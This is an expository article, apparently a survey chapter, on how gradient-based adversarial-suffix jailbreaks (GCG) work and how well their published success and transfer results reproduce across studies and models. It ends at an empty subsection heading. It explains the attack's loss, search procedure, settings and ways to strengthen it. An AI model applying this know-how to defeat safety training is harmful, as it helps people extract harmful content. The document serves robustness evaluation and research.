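# Reproducibility of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Language Models

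## How gradient-based suffix attacks work and what it means to reproduce one

A large language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it and repeats. In a chat assistant, a chat template adds control tokens and usually a system message around the user's words, so the model's input includes text that the user didn't type.

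Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, by fine-tuning the model on example answers and, often, on people's preferences between pairs of answers. After this training, an apology is by far the most likely start to a reply to such a request. The training changes the probabilities of different replies without removing what the model learned earlier, so an input that shifts the probabilities back can produce the answer the developers wanted to suppress. People first found these inputs, known as jailbreaks, by hand.

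A white-box attack automates the search. The attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the input would affect the output. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are free to download. To attack a closed product, the attacker has to build the string on an open model and hope that it also works there.

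*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm on which most later work builds. GCG appends an adversarial suffix, a short and often unreadable string of tokens, to the user's unchanged request and improves the suffix one token at a time.

### The token-forcing loss

The search needs a number to lower, and Zou and colleagues used the improbability of a particular opening to the reply. Their target is an affirmative sentence that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by whatever the user asked for. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because many different answers would do equally well and an answer to one request is useless for the next. The target repeats the request because a search aimed only at the word "Sure" could succeed with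 a suffix that tells the model to drop the question and tell a joke.

Write $x_{1:n}$ for everything the model reads (template, request and suffix) and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the target response. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

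Suppose the target opening has eight tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one half, given the earlier ones. The whole opening then has a probability of 1 in 256, and the loss is about 5.5. At 0.9 per token, the probability is 43% and the loss is about 0.84. The attacker minimizes the loss by changing only the suffix tokens.

The method assumes that a model that has begun to comply will continue to do so. This is often true, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) includes a reply to a request about shoplifting in which the model Starling-7B-β opens with "Sure, here's a guide" and then explains how to avoid theft. The search had produced the intended opening, but the attack failed because the model didn't go on to comply with the request.

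### One step of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. About 640,000 of these differ from the current suffix in a single token, and scoring each one takes a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). GCG uses the gradient to narrow these 640,000 down to a shortlist.

GCG treats each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to that vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If $g$ is the gradient at some position, then swapping token $a$ for token $b$ there changes the loss by roughly $g_b - g_a$. Since $g_a$ is the same for every replacement, the most promising ones have the most negative $g_b$. GCG keeps the best $k$ at each position, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all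 positions.

These estimates are crude because a gradient describes small changes, and replacing a token is never small. GCG therefore draws a random batch of $B$ swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes the true loss. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the current suffix, and the next step starts by computing a new gradient.

The paper's pseudocode replaces the current suffix with the best of the $B$ candidates even when that candidate is worse. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, so it makes sense to keep the lowest-loss suffix from the whole run rather than the last one, as Zou and colleagues and Meade and colleagues do in their transfer experiments.

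GCG's default settings are 20 suffix tokens, $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 steps. That gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible single swaps per step, of which GCG tries 512, a tenth. Over 500 steps it evaluates 256,000 candidates, each requiring a forward pass, and computes 500 gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose *TROPT* framework provides one interface to many such search algorithms, report that a run of the original GCG takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations on models of 8 to 26 billion parameters. On a 12-billion-parameter model with one workstation graphics card, their runs took between 1 and 2.5 hours, depending on whose code they used.

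### Where the researcher has to choose

Almost every number in that description is a setting, and papers that report a "GCG" result use very different values. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a popular reimplementation, keeps the original batch size and $k$ by default but runs 250 steps. The first usage example in its documentation has 500 steps, a batch of 64 and $k = 64$, so copying the example gives a search of quite different size from using the defaults. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) applies GCG to another problem, recovering a model's input from its output, with 700 steps of 700 candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) runs only 25 steps, and *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), which attacks a model that does not generate text strictly from left to right, runs 30 to 60 steps with small batches.

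| Source | Steps | Candidates per step | k | Candidates in a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 500 | 512 | 256 | 256,000 |
| Gray Swan AI, defaults | 250 | 512 | 256 | 128,000 |
| Gray Swan AI, first example | 500 | 64 | 64 | 32,000 |
| *GPT, But Backwards* | 700 | 700 | 128 | 490,000 |
| *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* | 25 | 512 (default) | 64 | 12,800 |
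| *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* | 30–60 | 16–64 | 10–32 | 480–3,840 |

The last column is steps times candidates. The smallest search in the table is more than 500 times smaller than the original. There can be good reasons for this, especially limited hardware, but a reader who sees only the algorithm's name can't tell how large the search was. The pseudocode also varies. For example, the version of GCG in *GPT, But Backwards* accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss.

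A count of candidates leaves out other choices, including the string that starts the search and its length. Zou and colleagues start from a row of exclamation marks, Gray Swan AI from twenty copies of the letter x, and Ben-Tov and Sharif from random tokens. The original paper specifies a length of 20 tokens, but *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* gives the original starting point as ten exclamation marks.

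*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) compares several attacks in the GCG family that use different target responses. Plain GCG targets "Sure, here is". A variant called I-GCG uses its own template for the opening and also starts from a suffix that already worked on an easy request. Another variant, AdvPrefix, has uncensored models write candidate openings, keeps four per request, runs GCG on each and reports the best result. This quadruples the search and gives each request four chances to succeed, so its success rate is hard to compare with that of a single run.

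Implementations also differ in when they stop. The original recipe stops after 500 steps. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours and stopped early once the loss fell below a threshold. Gray Swan AI's code can stop as soon as the model's likeliest output matches the target exactly, though by default it does not. By default, the same code also discards candidates that would turn into different tokens when typed in as text, but the user can switch this off. Unless the user sets a seed, the number that fixes the random draws, two runs of the code will try different swaps and usually end with different suffixes.

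### One request or many, one model or two

The largest choice is whether to search for a per-request suffix, which only has to work on the request used in the search, or a universal suffix, a single string that should work on many requests, including new ones. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues sum the losses over 25 training requests, and sum the gradients after scaling each to the same length. They begin with one request and add the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all those already included, which worked better for them than starting with all 25. Once all 25 are included, evaluating each candidate takes 25 forward passes, so 500 steps can take up to 6.4 million passes.

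In the original results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one universal suffix succeeded more often than suffixes optimized for individual requests, even though a universal suffix might seem harder to find. The universal suffix succeeded on 88% of its training requests and 84% of 100 new ones, while the per-request suffixes succeeded on 56% of requests. The larger search for the universal suffix is a plausible reason, though the comparison does not isolate its effect.

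The line between request-specific and universal suffixes is also less firm than the definitions suggest. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a GCG suffix can be universal even when the search used a single request on a single model. A later version of the work, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* by Huang, Shah and colleagues, describes the common belief that suffixes from this kind of search are specific to one request. Universality seems to depend heavily on the model. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested per-request suffixes on other requests. On Mistral-7B, the best of them worked 93.1% of the time and beat suffixes that had reached a much lower loss. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, reuse succeeded less than 1% of the time.

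The surrogate model is the one the search runs on, and the target model is the one that receives the finished suffix. In a direct attack they are the same model. Transfer is success on a target that the search did not use. The 2023 paper drew so much attention because suffixes built on small open models transferred to GPT-3.5, where they worked on up to 86.6% of requests when a request counted as a success if any one of several suffixes worked. A search can use several surrogates at once by adding their losses, which is simplest when they share a vocabulary.

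The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, another language model or a person. Zou and colleagues use the term for two tests. In the first, the model has to output an exact harmful string, and in the second, it only has to make a reasonable attempt at a harmful task. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, per-request GCG scored 88% on the first and 99% on the second.

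ASR also gives the suffix credit for requests that the model would have answered anyway. Meade and colleagues therefore report a difference:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}})$$

The correction can be large. In their tests, the open model Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of a set of requests from AdvBench, the benchmark that came with the GCG paper, without any suffix. An ASR of 52% on that model would mean a ΔASR of 20 points. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the requests, so its ASR and ΔASR are the same. Setting negative values to zero can slightly inflate an average. If three suffixes change the success rate by +6, 0 and −6 points and the researcher applies the formula to each before averaging, the average is 2 points instead of 0.

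### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Someone who says that an attack did or did not reproduce may have rerun the original code, written their own from the paper's description, or checked whether the paper's conclusion holds on models it did not cover. Machine learning has no settled vocabulary for these, so it is safer to describe plainly what was done. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, cited in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), a different team tests reproducibility if it uses the same set-up and replicability if it uses a different one. These definitions leave it unclear which term applies to a new implementation. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) counts it as "independent reproducibility", *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) as replicability, and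 *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report of a programme at the NeurIPS conference, as robustness.

Even rerunning the same code may not reproduce an attack's results exactly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness tests whose developers worked hard on determinism, lists among its limitations that attacks may give slightly different results on different hardware, even with every seed held constant. Batch size can also alter the arithmetic slightly, and some chat templates insert the current date. A greedy search can amplify these small differences. If a rounding error changes which of 512 candidates has the lowest loss, the two runs continue from different suffixes and may never reach the same suffix again. An exact match is therefore too strict a test, and it is more sensible to compare the spread of results over several seeds.

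Reimplementing an attack from its paper tests whether the paper's description is complete. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with Gray Swan AI's on Gemma-3-12B-it, using the original settings, 15 harmful requests and three seeds per request. Over the 45 pairs of runs, the average final loss was 0.597 for their version and 0.633 for Gray Swan AI's, with standard deviations above 0.3, and their version had the lower loss in 25 pairs. This is about what two implementations of the same algorithm should produce. The check measured only loss on one model, and it did not compare either reimplementation with the 2023 code.

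Meade and colleagues compared their success rates with the original paper's, using the same kind of judge. The best of their three universal suffixes for Vicuna-7B reached 96.2% on the training requests, against 100% in the original. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best reached 84.6%, against 88% in the original, but the three suffixes averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Whether this counts as a successful reproduction depends on whether the original figure describes a typical run or a good one.

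In a much broader effort, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working code, 22 with the help of an official implementation and 8 from the text alone. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 points above the published ones. This average understates the typical gap because misses in opposite directions cancel. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their mean size was 5.7. The agents also made an extra repair attempt when a result fell more than ten points short but none when it came out too high, which raises the average slightly. The study is weak evidence about white-box attacks because most of its attacks work by rewriting the prompt, and where a paper reported several models, the team picked the newest GPT model. GPT models are mostly closed to gradient computation.

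The third meaning is that the paper's conclusion holds up, which it may not even when the numbers can be reproduced. Meade and colleagues say their results do not contradict the original measurements, some of which they matched. But after testing 13 open models, they reject the conclusion that GCG reliably produces suffixes that work across models. For closed models, even the original measurement may be impossible to repeat. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publication and expected their printed examples to stop working, so a later failure on the same product could reflect a patch, a new filter or a new model.

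### What a failed attack shows

People use these attacks to judge how safe a model is, but a low success rate can mean either that the model resists the attack or that the researcher ran a weak one. The original GCG paper compared four search algorithms on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each looking for a universal suffix of 20 tokens over 500 steps. On new requests, the older methods GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt succeeded 0%, 1% and 35% of the time, while GCG succeeded 84% of the time. A team that had tried only PEZ could have declared the model practically immune. AutoPrompt and GCG are nearly the same algorithm, except that AutoPrompt chooses one position before testing replacements, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions.

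The ambiguity remained with GCG. Meade and colleagues attacked Llama-2-13B-Chat directly, measured an average ΔASR of 4 points over three suffixes, and concluded that models with preference-based safety training are extremely hard to jailbreak this way. They also list as a limitation that some searches had not converged after 24 hours, and that two of the three suffixes for this model drew no harmful answer to any of the requests in the search. They argue that an average attacker would lack the resources for longer searches. That is a fair point, but it leaves open what a longer or better search would find.

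Ben-Tov and Sharif see the same problem across the field, where stronger search methods have been slow to reach common benchmarks and defences that pass the older tests can create a false sense of security. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) attributes part of the slow progress on robustness to faulty evaluations, whose noisy results hid which methods worked.

The final loss helps narrow down why an attack failed. In the original paper's tests of exact harmful strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, PEZ never succeeded and ended with an average loss of 4.5, while GCG ended at 0.3. A loss as high as 4.5 means the search never made the target likely, so the test gives little evidence of how the model behaves once an attack has forced its opening words. If both the loss and the success rate are low, the failure has a later cause, perhaps a model that starts to comply and then refuses, or a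 mismatch between the search and the final test. A single success shows that a model is vulnerable, provided the judge was right, but neither kind of failure proves that no working suffix exists.

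## Attempts to repeat the first transfer results

Most of the argument about reproducing GCG concerns transfer, because a suffix must transfer to work against a model whose weights are private. The 2023 paper reports several different transfer results, and whether a later study agrees with it depends a good deal on which result is compared.

### What the 2023 paper measured

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for their transfer test. They produced the first two by running the universal search twice, with different seeds, on 25 requests and two surrogates at once, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. For the third suffix, they added two more surrogates, Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. Vicuna and Guanaco are chat models that academic groups built on Meta's Llama models. They then appended each suffix to 388 requests that the search had not used and sent the resulting prompts to five commercial models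 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the percentage of the 388 requests that counted as answered.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request, plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
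| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of these strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The well-known 86.6% success rate comes from the bottom row, where the attacker tries up to four strings on each request (the three suffixes and a long one that joins them) and needs only one to work. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5, and a different one was best on GPT-4, at 34.5%. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate a lot on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

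The attack had even more chances to succeed against PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from it for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, so its 66.0% success rate allows up to 32 replies per request. Against Claude 2, the attack succeeded on only eight of 388 requests (2.1%).

The paper's summaries of these results don't quite agree. The introduction gives success rates of "up to 84%" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but the full results give 86.6% and 46.9%. Someone trying to reproduce "the GPT-4 result" could reasonably aim for 53.6%, 46.9%, 34.5% or 29.1%. The lowest figure comes from a single suffix and the highest from an attacker with several tries, so a replication that tested one suffix and got 30% could look like a failure or a success, depending on which figure it was compared with.

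Some of the paper's most striking examples also needed a person's help. When the suffixes failed to get requests past GPT-3.5, one author reworded them, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them through. The example of Claude 2 misbehaving starts with a word game that replaces the key terms before the harmful request is made. Neither step is part of the automated attack, so a replication that runs only the published algorithm probably won't match these results.

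Zou and colleagues allow for human judgement in deciding which replies count as successes, but the working rule that Meade and colleagues describe and reuse counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This rule can err in both directions. The list includes the words "illegal" and "unethical", so a complete answer with a warning that uses either word counts as a refusal, while an irrelevant reply that avoids the listed phrases counts as a success.

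The attack worked better on open models. Several that were not used in the search complied with close to 100% of requests, although telling one of them, Pythia-12B, to start with "Sure, here's" worked about as well. ChatGLM-6B was noticeably harder to attack.

### A wider set of targets

Meade and colleagues tested whether the attacks would transfer to a larger and tougher set of targets. They chose 13 open models. Six had safety training based on preferences between answers: two from Google's Gemma family, the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, and two versions of Starling-7B. The other seven had no such training: two Vicunas, two Guanacos, Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B. They began with the same groups of surrogate models as the original paper: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicunas together, and the two Vicunas with the two Guanacos. They ran the search three times for each group,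 for up to 24 hours a run.

AdvBench is repetitive (25 of its requests mention a bomb), so they also drew their 25 search requests from a more varied subset of 50. They judged replies with Llama-Guard, a classifier Meta trained to detect harmful content, instead of the list of phrases. They reported the results as ΔASR.

The main test used the same 25 requests as the search for suffixes. This favours the attack, because unfamiliar requests can't explain a suffix's failure. Even so, transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three surrogate groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only groups had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean ΔASR was zero. The formula for ΔASR never gives a negative value, so a mean of zero shows that no suffix raised the number of harmful answers from these three models.

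Meade and colleagues also tested whether suffixes found on better-defended models transfer more widely than those found on weakly defended ones. They ran the search on each of the six preference-trained models alone and on three pairs from the same family, again three times each. No suffix from another model transferred to either Llama-2 chat model. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7B and 13B Llama-2 chat models in either direction, although the two share a tokenizer, a chat template and a developer.

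Across the whole study, they made 63 suffixes from 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates. Even the best of these showed almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, which is much stronger evidence than three failed runs would be. However, the result covers only GCG suffixes from fairly small surrogates. It is also coarse, even before considering confidence intervals, because with 25 requests, one extra harmful answer adds four percentage points.

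### What reproduced and what did not

In an appendix, Meade and colleagues largely reproduced the original paper's results. They copied its set-up closely, with the four-model surrogate group, 500 steps, the list of refusal phrases and the same 388 test requests. Four open models appear in both studies. Without any suffix, three of them came within 3 points of the original figures, and Guanaco-7B differed by 9.6 points. With suffixes, the results were similar to the original or, for Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, higher.

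Two teams sent the same requests, without any attack, to what should be the same Guanaco-7B model and used the same kind of judge, but their results differed by almost ten points. Whatever the cause, a difference of that size between two attack results on this model could also be unrelated to the attack.

Single-model attacks were harder to match. On 100 new requests, the best of three suffixes for Vicuna-7B succeeded 93.3% of the time, close to the original 98%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best reached 59.7%, against 84% in the original, and the average was 38.0%. Meade and colleagues attribute the differences to the random choice of 25 training requests and point to the large spread between their own runs. This is plausible, but mishandling a whitespace token on Llama-2 can also change the success rate. One suffix in the original and three in the repeat are too few to separate these causes.

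They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little on GPT-4.

Later tests mostly reproduced the original measurements when the set-up matched, but gave weaker support for the broader claim on new targets. The results come closest to a direct conflict on Llama 2. The abstract of the 2023 paper lists LLaMA-2-Chat among the open models that produced objectionable content when given the Vicuna suffix, while Meade and colleagues got none from Llama-2-7B-Chat with suffixes of the same kind. But the abstract gives no success rate for these models, and a few successes among hundreds of requests would make its claim true.

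Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as reliable and consistent. Meade and colleagues call GCG unreliable because most runs fail to find a good suffix, and they call transfer inconsistent when a suffix doesn't work on a majority of other models. These are sensible standards for a claim of universality, but an attacker who wants to break one product needs only one suffix that works on it, and may not mind discarding the rest. The 2024 paper also explicitly does not claim that preference-trained models have no transferable suffixes. The published version's more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, suits the evidence better than the earlier flat statement that triggers are not universal.

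### Is preference training the reason?

Meade and colleagues think the pattern occurs because preference-based safety training makes a model robust to these attacks, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers only teaches it to refuse.

Their best evidence comes from three models they trained themselves. Starting from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, they fine-tuned one model on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a second on a dataset that included 2,000 safety examples, and a third on data that a base model had generated from a few written guidelines. Without a suffix, all three looked safe. The model trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for preference-trained Starling-7B-β. Under GCG, the three models began to give harmful answers within the first few steps of the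 search, while Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β took much longer to do so and did so less often.

The comparison between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its copy is useful because both come from the same base model and refuse nearly the same requests when not under attack. It shows that a low rate of harmful answers is a poor guide to how well a model resists a search. It is weaker evidence about preference training in particular, because the copy was trained in one pass through a set of single-turn conversations, while Meta's training differed in scale and content as well as method.

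The suffixes that worked on fine-tuned models also worked on requests not used in the search. On the four models that Meade and colleagues show in most detail, ΔASR was higher on 25 unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. Suffixes also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which the search had not covered. They worked less well on the Q-Harm benchmark. Some of that shortfall may come from the benchmark, because it includes a question about which country the Dutch live in, and the correct answer is harmless with or without a suffix.

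Two models don't fit the explanation. OpenChat-3.5-7B had no preference-based safety training, yet transferred suffixes often failed on it. GPT-3.5 had such training, and suffixes from Vicuna worked on it in both studies. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made the surrogate in some sense a copy of the target. If that is right, resemblance between surrogate and target matters at least as much as the kind of safety training, and comparing targets only by training method will confuse the two effects.

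### Resistance to direct attack

Meade and colleagues also call preference-trained models extremely hard to jailbreak by direct attack. One of their examples is Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the average ΔASR was 4 points. The model answered none of the 25 requests without a suffix, and two of the three suffixes failed on every request, so the third must have succeeded on 3 requests, or 12%.

Many of the searches on preference-trained models had not converged, so they show mainly that attacking these models with GCG takes a lot of computation. The three suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is also preference-trained, averaged 50% success on the training requests, but the best of them succeeded on more than four in five, nearly matching the original result. "Extremely hard to jailbreak" is therefore a poor description of this model.

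An attacker with the weights can also run several searches and keep the best suffix, since testing a suffix on the surrogate takes much less compute than finding one. The mean over runs describes what a single attempt will probably achieve, while the maximum is closer to what an attacker who runs several searches will get. The difference hardly matters on Vicuna-7B, where most runs succeed. On preference-trained models, results vary so much between runs that the mean and maximum lead to different conclusions about the same model. The evidence suggests that GCG is slower and much less dependable on these models, but does not show that they can withstand it.

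Higher success rates in later direct attacks don't necessarily count against Meade and colleagues either. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, ran GCG on five distilled models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and recorded success rates between 33% and 55%. These rates aren't comparable to the earlier figure of 4 points, because the same models had complied with 34% to 42% of the requests when asked directly. Subtracting these baselines leaves changes of −0.9, +2.2, +3.1, −5.7 and +15.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The suffix made harmful answers less common on two of the five models. Most of the apparent success came from the models' willingness to answer without an attack, which is a separate problem from vulnerability to GCG.

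The safest comparison is between attacks on the same model, with the same requests and judge. Llama-2-7B-Chat is the only preference-trained model for which two teams have closely matched direct results. Their best runs agree to within a few points on training requests but differ by about 24 points on new ones.

### Thirty other jailbreaks

Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt 30 attacks with an average deviation of only +0.26 points, which looks very successful next to this uneven record. If jailbreak results reproduce this well, the trouble with GCG transfer might seem to be an exception.

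But none of the 30 attacks uses gradients, so Fang and colleagues' result does not directly show whether a GCG suffix transfers. The attacks change the wording of a request, for example by hiding it in a story, a puzzle or a piece of code, and some revise the prompt based on the target's reply. The target was a GPT model in 29 of the 30 reproductions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other. Fang and colleagues list white-box attacks as future work because their software cannot yet pass gradients between a model and an attack.

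The agreement is also less close than that average suggests, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For three of the attacks, the printed gap doesn't match the two success rates beside it. TrojFill, for example, fell 9.5 points, from 97.0% to 87.5%, but the gap is printed as 6.3. Recalculating all 30 gaps from the success rates leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap from 5.7 points to 5.9.

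The extra repair step matters more. For six attacks with large shortfalls, a second, more capable agent looked for the cause and patched the code, and five of the six improved. By the team's figures, the average shortfall in this group shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Averaged over all 30 attacks, the improvement is about 1.7 points, so without the repairs the mean gap would have been around −1.5 instead of +0.26. Attacks that came out 10 points too high were not checked this way, although a bug can raise a success rate as easily as lower it.

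The largest positive gap, for example, was for an attack called SATA-MLM, which rose from 68% to 88%. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger retries and better handling of the masked keyword. Their version is a better attack than the published one and may well be useful, but as a reproduction it missed the original result by 20 percentage points.

The experiments on how the agents work are more useful for understanding the GCG disputes. For five attacks, they compared code written from the paper alone with code written with access to the official implementation. The average success rate was 66.5% with the paper alone and 86.3% with the official implementation, while the papers had reported 77.0%. The gap was widest for GTA, the most complicated attack, at 48.6 points. Most of the information missing from the papers concerned details such as default settings and output formats,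 which the original researchers may not have thought worth including.

The choice of agent had a similar effect. When the team replaced the language model that plans each implementation, the rebuilt GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, while that of PUZZLED, a simpler attack, changed by less than 3 percentage points. The published attacks were the same throughout, so a low success rate from a reimplementation can reflect the person or program that did the reimplementing. This is more likely for more intricate attacks. GCG has many settings, so it is probably more intricate than its short pseudocode suggests.

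A faithful reimplementation can still produce a different result. Fang and colleagues checked four of the rebuilt attacks line by line against the original code and judged them all faithful in substance, yet one of them, ReNeLLM, scored 13.5 points above its published result. They found only small differences, such as a sampling temperature fixed at 0.5 where the original draws a new value for each call. A gap that large between two versions of GCG would easily lead researchers to dispute whether the attack works.

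### Commercial models that nobody can test again

The most famous results in the 2023 paper concern models whose weights were never available to download. Researchers therefore cannot repeat those tests on the same weights, as they can with an open model.

Zou and colleagues recorded the versions of the OpenAI models they used, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, where the final digits stand for dates in March 2023. This is good practice, but it helps only while OpenAI keeps those versions running. Providers withdraw old models as new ones arrive, and a product name like "GPT-4" covers several sets of weights. The helper models that some attacks use can also become unavailable. One attack that Fang and colleagues rebuilt relied by default on a helper model from a provider that was no longer available to them, so they replaced it with an OpenAI model.

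Companies can also change the filters and system messages around a model without announcing it. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to screen messages before they reached the model, while the programming interface did not. The same suffix could therefore fail on the website and work through the interface, even though both used the same weights. Meade and colleagues explain that they say little about commercial models partly because they couldn't know which filters and system messages the companies used, or whether the companies had already patched the models against similar suffixes. Their weak result on GPT-4 could mean that the original figure was lucky, that their suffixes were worse, or that OpenAI had changed something in the months between, and no experiment from outside the company can distinguish these explanations.

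Wu and colleagues are more confident, stating that the OpenAI interface they used adds no moderation and that their figures therefore show the models' raw output. This may be true, but users of the interface cannot check it.

Their results are nonetheless among the few later figures for transferred GCG suffixes on dated GPT versions. They used HarmBench, which covers a wider range of requests than AdvBench, and a fine-tuned classifier as judge. The next table compares their figures with those for the best single short suffix from 2023. All numbers are percentages, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

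| Source | Model version | Request alone | With transferred suffix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0301 | 1.8 | 47.4 | +45.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 22.2 | 38.6 | +16.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 33.8 | 42.6 | +8.8 |
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4 0314 | 8.0 | 34.5 | +26.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 0613 | 20.9 | 22.5 | +1.6 |
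| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 9.7 | 22.3 | +12.6 |

The suffixes appear to have added far less in the later tests (last column), although the GPT-3.5 results in the fourth column are roughly similar, at 47%, 39% and 43%. This comparison of what the suffixes added is loose, because the model versions, suffixes, requests and judges all differed between tests.

The later numbers may also be unreliable. Wu and colleagues give the same figure in both GPT-4 rows for transferred GCG as for PAIR, an unrelated attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. Their five figures for transferred GCG on DeepSeek models also reappear in a separate set of results under the name of a third attack. At least some of these entries are probably copying errors. If the DeepSeek figures do belong to transferred GCG, the suffixes did worse than the plain request on all five models. The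 study dates from 2025, but all four GPT versions are from 2023, so it can't show how newer products respond.

Fang and colleagues come closer to that, though with attacks of a different kind. They ran all 30 of their rebuilt attacks on ten models, with the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. TAP, an attack that refines its prompts by trial and error, had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o, and their version reached 86% in the matched test. On GPT-5.1, TAP and five other attacks scored 0%. One of those five, from 2025, had a published rate of 94% on GPT-4.

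On the same GPT-5.1, however, an attack called JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as its developers had reported for GPT-4o, so the results do not establish steady progress in safety. The average over all 30 attacks was 29.5%, but almost none of the individual attacks had a success rate close to that. Similarly, if a 2023 suffix failed on a current product, that would show only that this suffix no longer works there. Finding out whether white-box transfer still works would require running new searches on current surrogates and testing the results on current targets, and the answer would apply to those versions only until the companies changed them.

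Four of the ten models in that comparison (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B) have weights that anyone can download, so another team could check those results years from now by running the same attacks on the same weights. The six closed models may soon be unavailable, which would leave only the published numbers.

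## Experiments that change the surrogate model

The repeat tests changed the surrogate, the targets, the requests and the judge in various combinations, so they give only a rough idea of the surrogate's effect. Isolating that effect requires running the same search on two or more surrogates and testing the suffixes on the same targets. Meade and colleagues did this with 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates, but saw so little transfer that their results can hardly be used to rank the surrogates. Later comparisons found more transfer, but most were side results in papers promoting a new search method.

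### The same attacks from two surrogates

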